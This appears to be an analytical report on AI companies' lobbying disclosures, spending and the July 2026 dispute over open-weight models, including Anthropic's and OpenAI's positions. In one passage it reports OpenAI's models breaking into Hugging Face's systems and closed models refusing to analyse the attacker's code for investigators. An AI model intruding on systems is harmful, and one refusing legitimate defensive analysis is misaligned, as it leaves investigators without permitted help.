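Companies make some of their requests to governments in writing and others through lobbyists in meetings. Many of these contacts are recorded under disclosure rules in Washington and Brussels. The records cover far more lobbying than the papers and letters reporters have obtained, but they give much less detail about each contact.

### Disclosure rules

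The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying of the US federal government. Lobbyists and the firms that employ them must file reports every quarter, according to ProPublica's database of filings. A company's report lists the amount it spent that quarter, the issues it lobbied on, the bodies it contacted and the names of its lobbyists. The company doesn't have to state its position or break down its spending by issue. The form also has no line for state lobbying, such as the labs' lobbying on California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

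Companies can calculate the sum using the Act's definition of lobbying or either of two definitions from tax law, so two companies' totals may count different activities. In practice, they also have a lot of freedom in how they describe an issue. OpenAI hired an outside firm, Miller Strategies, in November 2024, and the firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists the subject as "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment". The registration includes one lobbyist's previous work for Vice President Mike Pence, but not what OpenAI wanted him to ask for.

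Companies that lobby the EU's institutions list their estimated yearly lobbying costs and the laws they follow in a Transparency Register. Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments publish their meetings with lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament do too, but for most of 2023 only those with a leading role, such as negotiating a bill, were required to. A typical meeting record gives the date, the participants and a few words on the subject. The European records are therefore better for finding out who met whom, and the American ones for finding out which bills a company followed.

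### Anthropic's filing for April to June 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 20 July, is more detailed than many. In *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put the company's lobbying spending for the quarter at a record $1.97 million.

| Part of the form | Anthropic's entry | What it reveals about open weights |
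|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.97 million | Nothing, because the sum covers every subject |
| Issue areas | Seven, including computing, defence, health care and labour | Nothing |
| Specific issues | 25 entries under computing, 12 of them numbered bills | Anthropic lobbied on distillation and export controls, which can affect open developers |
| Bodies contacted | Both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments | Who could have heard a request about open weights |
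| Lobbyists | Seven names | Whom a reporter could ask |

The words "open weights" and "open source" do not appear in any of the 25 entries. Distillation appears in three, one of them for a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act. The entries don't show whether Anthropic asked for a narrow law against fraudulent accounts, a broad one that would also bind honest start-ups, or changes to an overly broad bill.

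For some bills, a reader can infer Anthropic's likely position from its public statements. It had pressed for tighter chip controls since early 2025, so it probably wanted some version of the Chip Security Act to pass, though the filing doesn't show this. Public statements are less help with the broadest entry, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Under that entry, lobbyists could have asked for open models to be tested before release, for small developers to be exempt from testing, or for open models to be left alone.

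Even an entry that looks relevant can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June and that the company had to take models offline. The lobbyists who contacted Commerce about export controls that quarter may have been trying to get the controls on their own company's models lifted. The previous filing supports this reading, since Anthropic (2026) reported no contact with Commerce or the Treasury between January and March. The second-quarter filing also lists the diffusion rule on chip exports, about a year after the administration rescinded it. Anthropic may have carried the entry over from earlier reports, so it doesn't prove that anyone discussed the rule that spring.

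OpenAI discloses less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and names no bills. The fullest description of an issue is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Like Anthropic's, the report doesn't mention open weights.

Lobbyists may still have discussed open-weight models. Two days after Anthropic signed its filing, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The disclosure rules would have allowed lobbyists to list such warnings under national security, cybersecurity or simply "artificial intelligence".

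### Spending by closed labs and by advocates of open weights

The table gives federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, published Issue One's first-quarter figures. In the last column, Anthropic's lobbying subjects come from its own filings, and the rest come from Axios's July article and its earlier report, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

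| Company | January to March | April to June | Half-year | Some of the subjects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 | Child safety, privacy, encryption, AI |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | Child safety, copyright, chips, AI training for workers |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | Tax, digital trade, software patents, AI in education |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.53 | Military procurement, export controls, distillation, energy |
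| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.55 | Export controls |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Each total covers all of a company's federal lobbying. This matters most for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large businesses outside AI. For example, Meta may have spent most of its $13.1 million on child safety and privacy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals come closer to measuring AI lobbying, but they also include issues unrelated to other developers' models, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude.

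Meta and Nvidia are the natural companies to compare with the closed labs, because Meta publishes the weights of some of its strongest models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter on Nvidia's website, calls for "a strong, open ecosystem" in the United States. Meta and Nvidia together spent about $15.7 million on lobbying in the half-year. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $15.1 million, of which Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for $5.7 million, less than half of Meta's total. Microsoft is hard to place on either side because it has a large stake in OpenAI's success but published the same letter as Nvidia (Microsoft, 2026).

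The totals therefore give no reason to think that closed labs used money to overwhelm the case for open weights. They don't rule it out either, because they don't show how much each company spent on that issue. The comparison also leaves out the small companies and research groups that publish open models, few of which could afford to lobby in Washington.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later. Axios connected the increase with the Pentagon dispute, and the entries on procurement and "acceptable use policy" in the first-quarter filing support that explanation. Competition from Chinese open models also became much stronger over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the increase.

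Lobbying figures sometimes differ between organisations. For the second quarter, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, both lower than Issue One's figures. Issue One counted Google's parent company, Alphabet, and may have included filings by related companies that Axios left out.

Newer figures are available for some companies. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the previous one, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million.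 The two groups must have counted differently, so the $7.5 million figure can't be added to the table.

Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. Both figures exclude lobbying on subjects such as tax, but neither separates lobbying on open weights from lobbying on other AI policy.

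Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the technology sector's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mostly because the largest companies spent more. This total is also hard to interpret because it covers the sector's lobbying on all issues.

### Meetings on AI in Brussels in 2023

The Observatory also counted lobbying meetings held in 2023, the year legislators settled the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the Parliament, it used data collected on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a project that gathers the Parliament's public records. Members had registered 12,924 meetings with lobbyists since January. The Observatory classed a meeting as AI-related if the entry's title or related-subject field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories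 such as industry, trade associations, civil society and academia.

The records include 277 meetings on AI, about 2% of the total. Industry and trade associations took part in 185 of them, or two-thirds, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. Civil society groups had about one in ten. The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Senior officials there held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their advisers.

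The method misses meetings that members didn't register or labelled only "digital policy", and it includes any meeting about AI, even if nobody mentioned the Act. It also groups companies with opposite interests in open weights under "industry". If Google, Meta and a start-up that publishes its models each met the same official, those would count as three industry meetings. The figures are good evidence that companies had far more access than their critics, but they can't show whether closed labs had more than open developers.

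The timing of the meetings is more informative. Parliament had 67 meetings in March 2023, the busiest month, when members proposed obligations for general-purpose AI. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. The threat of new duties for model makers evidently prompted the lobbying, which fits the view that the labs wanted lighter rules for themselves. But developers of open models faced the same threat, so they had the same reason to ask for meetings.

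The public learns what lobbyists asked for only if someone describes the meeting or releases a document. Freedom-of-information requests can reach the Commission's notes but not those of individual members of Parliament. One member, Kim van Sparrentak of the Dutch Greens, described her meetings to the Observatory. She said OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT, told her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and called for "flexibility". She also said Microsoft's ethics staff wanted voluntary rather than compulsory commitments. According to the Commission's minutes of a meeting that March, Microsoft asked for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

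These accounts match the written requests to move duties from model makers to deployers, and none of them includes a complaint about open models. But they cover only a few meetings. An entry labelled "AI Act" doesn't show whether a lobbyist asked for open models to be exempt, for open models to face stricter tests, or for a longer deadline.

The European counts also leave out lobbying of national governments, which became the most important channel late in the negotiations. Mistral AI opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 under Cédric O, a former French minister. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, written by a researcher at the Observatory, credits O with a key role in persuading the French government to oppose rules for foundation models. Mistral is an open developer, and its access to the French government may have mattered more that autumn than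 dozens of registered meetings in Parliament.

### Trade associations and political committees

Some lobbyists speak for both open and closed companies. Issue One found that the six companies in the spending table paid for 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, including 31 at outside firms that represented two or more of the six. Trade associations also speak for members of both kinds. In 2024, two associations with closed-lab backing, BSA and MLCommons, advised NTIA against restricting open weights.

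The AI industry spends more on campaign donations than on federal lobbying. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political committees and allied groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, but also Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had questioned AI companies' warnings about open models.

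The committees' stated aims are broader than open weights. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and that the opposing committee, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. A candidate from either camp could vote for or against limits on open models, so the donations aren't requests for a particular policy on open models.

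## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the reports of private lobbying

In July 2026, several news organisations reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately pressing officials to act against Chinese open-weight models. The reports came out during a public dispute over a letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed the letter late, and Anthropic declined to sign it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying filings don't show what either company wanted from the government on open weights.

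### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

Officials in Washington were considering action on Chinese open models before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. On 15 July, Albergotti's *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026) described weeks of "murmurs in DC" about a coming White House move. K3 came out almost immediately afterwards, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had written about it by 16 July. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the price, which strengthened the position of officials who wanted restrictions.

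Moonshot did not offer the weights for download until 27 July, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Most of the argument that month was therefore about an open-weight model that the public could not yet download.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried several times in 2025 to limit Chinese open models, and that K3 was reviving those efforts. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from accessing their models without a licence. It had also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Two security bodies had considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. The White House had considered an order allowing companies to host these models only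 if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four plans, but some of those officials had since left.

The order on hosting could have acted as a ban without formally being one, because few cloud companies would accept open-ended liability for a model they hadn't made and that their customers could get elsewhere for free.

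The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions over distillation, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios also defended open weights and called legitimate distillation vital. On 22 July nearly 200 American start-ups asked President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). The next day British and American government testers published a joint evaluation that found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The result weakened the cybersecurity case for treating K3 as an emergency.

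### What the signatories asked for

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on Friday 24 July, in his first post on X. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked policymakers for three things:

- **Public support:** more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods.
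- **Restraint:** no "premature restrictions on open models" that would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad.
- **A narrow approach to distillation:** targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models, leaving ordinary distillation alone.

They conceded that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

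The wording leaves signatories a lot of freedom. "Premature" implies that a later restriction might be acceptable. The letter takes no position on whether powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. It also mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. A company could sign it and still want the government to sanction Moonshot for distillation.

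Many signatories had money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that open models bring Nvidia more chip customers, particularly if OpenAI and Anthropic begin making their own chips. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would gain from cheaper models. Its head of AI said that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure" and that everyone in the business would welcome it.

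### Who signed, and when

Reports gave very different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing.

| Date | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | The original document on Nvidia's website |
| Soon afterwards | 77 | PPC Land, which dates this count to 24 July |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft's page for the letter |

The figure of 77 signatories from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, probably describes the list a few days after the letter came out. That list includes OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The later counts come from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) and from Microsoft, whose full list still lacked Anthropic.

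Microsoft, one of the four companies this report groups as closed labs, was among the letter's original 25 signatories. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Masnick credits Nvidia.

### What reporters said about private lobbying

On 26 July, an article by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press alleged that OpenAI and Anthropic had held closed-door talks with American regulators to push for tighter limits on open models. The financial website Eastmoney republished it as *OpenAI、Anthropic被曝游说封堵开源模型* (2026), roughly "OpenAI and Anthropic reported to be lobbying to block open models".

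The article cites "multiple people familiar with the matter". It names no person, agency, proposed measure or earlier news report, and it includes no reply from either company to the allegation. It is also inconsistent about which models the lobbying targeted. The opening refers to open models in general, but a later passage says the two companies wanted tighter limits on Chinese ones.

The most likely source of the Cailian Press report is the New York Times. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarised a Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. But Cailian Press doesn't credit the Times, so the connection is an inference, and its version is best treated as an unsourced, second-hand claim.

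A later Times report drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Five of them described options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two would persuade the White House and lock in their lead before going public. Some of the industry sources may have worked for competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder disclosed that the Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

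The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* gave the most specific account. The administration was then finishing a framework for reviewing frontier models. Unnamed sources said that both companies were warning about Chinese open models and wanted the reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The two companies had discussed a preliminary test of abilities such as hacking to decide which models needed a longer review. Some rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable.

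Each side in that disagreement asked for rules that would burden the other. A capability test is still easier to defend than a list of companies, because it would cover a dangerous model whoever made it. It might also have exempted K3, given its weak results in the joint evaluation.

The most serious allegation has the weakest support. A single source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source named no company, and "allies" could mean investors or think tanks acting on their own.

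### What the companies denied

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Axios that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. His denial doesn't rule out that colleagues asked for a ban, or that anyone at OpenAI, including him, asked for something milder. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, Brockman called it "definitely a technical issue." That would be an odd answer from a company campaigning for sanctions, as OpenAI supposedly was.

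An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI did not explain how the framework would treat open weights. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but Amodei had already published a denial that the company had ever sought a ban.

Together, the reports make it likely that both companies warned officials about Chinese open models. Axios, The Information and the Times each reported such warnings, and Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive's warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. The claim that they asked for restrictions on Chinese developers is also plausible, because OpenAI had suggested in March 2025 that data centres in allied countries could be barred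 from using some Chinese models, and Anthropic was openly asking for action on distillation. No comparable evidence supports the claim that either company sought a ban on open models in general.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Amodei published Anthropic's position late on the Monday after the letter appeared. The statement centres on two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. The lesser is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously.

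Anthropic argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not address the threat from foreign armies or criminals, because a foreign army could keep its best model secret and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The point about criminals is weaker for models too large to run at home. Criminals would need to rent servers to run them, and a ban could block their access to American servers, though they could still rent abroad.

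Amodei supported three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. He also thought tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones, and whether new training methods can make them safer. According to a footnote described by PPC Land, Anthropic wanted the government's help with distillation because it can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have extracted a great deal, and new fake accounts keep replacing those it bans.

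He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also accepted their targeted approach to distillation. But he rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Open models could favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code. Investigators used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web. The incident is a good example of what the signatories meant. Amodei's example was biology, where an attacker might work quickly but a vaccine takes years. Software defenders can often repair a flaw within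 days of finding it.

Anthropic's alternative in cybersecurity is to give selected organisations early access to its strongest models without handing over the weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, the UK AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the frontier by a few months in cybersecurity. Selected defenders could use those months to repair flaws before open models catch up, but organisations that Anthropic didn't select would get no head start.

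### Whether Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban

Amodei's denial was about a ban on open-weight models "as a category". Anthropic's public requests are consistent with his denial, although some of them could have stopped particular releases.

| Date | Anthropic's position | Possible effect on open releases |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Told the Senate that models should pass rigorous tests before release, and that releasing ever larger open models could become very dangerous | Would block models that failed |
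| August 2024 | Gave qualified support to California's SB 1047 after the sponsor softened it | More duties and liability for the largest models, but no ban |
| March 2025 | Asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" | Would block publication if the restrictions covered published weights |
| Summer 2026 | Backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months | More testing and public reporting, but no ban |
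| By July 2026 | Proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release, as aviation authorities do with aircraft | Could block individual models |

Axios described the Massachusetts bill, which would also have let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without the six-monthly tests. Axios reported on the proposed regulator in another article.

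Anthropic's export request of March 2025 is the closest thing to a counterexample. But Anthropic did not ask to end the exemption for published material, so it was probably referring to weights that companies keep secret.

"Never advocated" is therefore accurate as far as the public record shows, though Anthropic has long supported rules under which a government could forbid the release of an open model it found too dangerous. The public record can't show whether anyone at Anthropic said more in private.

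### The case against Amodei's position

Masnick put the main objection to Anthropic's position on open models in a headline on the technology policy site Techdirt on 29 July, writing that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Masnick compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that became part of the internet's infrastructure, and argued that developers around the world will build on whichever open models are best, so restrictions would ensure that they built on foreign ones. Masnick also regarded distillation as a form of learning, and thought complaints about it sounded hollow from companies that had trained on other people's work, such as Anthropic, which had paid a large settlement over pirated books.

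The objection fits some of Amodei's measures better than others. Chip controls are meant to make Chinese models worse, and the best open models are mostly Chinese. If the controls work, people who rely on open models will have weaker ones unless American publishers make up the difference. Action against distillation would remove a cheap way to catch up. Mandatory tests could stop the strongest open releases, because users can remove the models' safeguards.

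Masnick also doubted that Moonshot could have built K3 by distilling Fable 5, and the dates give his doubt some support. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June after a government order. It stayed offline for nearly three weeks, so by mid-July customers had been able to use it for only about two and a half weeks in total. But a lab could still have used the outputs late in training, and MiniMax had allegedly begun distilling an earlier Claude model within a day of its release.

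The best reply to Masnick is that most of what people value in open models would survive Amodei's measures. A hospital could still run a published model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its records private. Nobody would lose a model they had already downloaded, and small developers would be exempt from the tests. Labs could still distil a model with its owner's permission. The measures do threaten the supply of new open models near the frontier. That would be a serious loss, especially for customers who want an alternative to the closed labs, but it is narrower than "everything that makes them good".

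The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered the same capability. About 100 cybersecurity leaders backed the company, arguing that the order took the best models away from defenders. Supporters of open weights make the same argument against a ban on Chinese models, saying that the capability would remain available and only people who obey the rules would lose it.

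Amodei's statement, published after most of this criticism, partly answers it, because he used similar reasoning to reject a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Selling access to a model also differs from publishing it, because a seller can still intervene. But if an equivalent model is already in circulation, withholding another adds little safety. Anthropic relied on that point in June, and an open developer could make the same argument when a regulator tests its model.

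### What the late signatures show

Google gave up little by signing. It publishes the Gemma models and sells access to other developers' open models through its cloud service. According to the Times, its executives already worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would win restrictions. The letter is also compatible with Google's earlier caution about powerful open models, because a company can favour withholding dangerous future models and still oppose "premature" limits. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards scheme for frontier AI under federal oversight. Google could sign the letter without withdrawing that proposal.

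OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. The Decoder presented it as at odds with the reported lobbying, but OpenAI could support American open models and still want action against Chinese ones, as it had in March 2025. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may also have feared a precedent for letting officials decide which models companies could offer. It had needed to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, just after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI may therefore have opposed a ban partly to protect its own releases.

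An older email shows that a company can support openness for competitive reasons. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else released one. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison reproduced it.

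Altman wrote the email for colleagues, so it is unusually direct evidence of motive. It shows that he saw open rivals as a commercial threat as early as 2022. But he proposed competing with them by giving away a model, and he asked nothing of any government. The email is also nearly four years older than the letter, so it can't show why OpenAI signed.

Neither late signature proves a change of policy. Both companies signed after their absence had become news, and the letter did not commit them to anything new. Anthropic could probably have agreed to most of the letter too, but it stayed out because of two claims about safety. Staying out did some harm to its reputation, which suggests that it took those claims seriously, though it also had more to lose from open competition than Google did.

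### From August to December

The administration's framework, finished in early August, largely left open models alone. Companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that, under the text, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. If OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the reviews to cover open competitors, they did not succeed. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

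The framework did not settle what would happen to Chinese models, because their developers had no reason to volunteer for an American review. The Times reported that the administration had backed away from sanctions and bans after the industry protested, and had turned instead to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no harsh measures before a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September.

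*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation, and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own defences, including one that stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that could help them extract the model's reasoning. These defences affect Anthropic's customers but put no duty on anyone who publishes a model.

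Of Amodei's three measures, the government acted most firmly on chips, with the November rule on remote access. In early December Congress was still considering tougher chip controls and a bill on open models. Mandatory testing, which OpenAI had also requested in September, remained a proposal.
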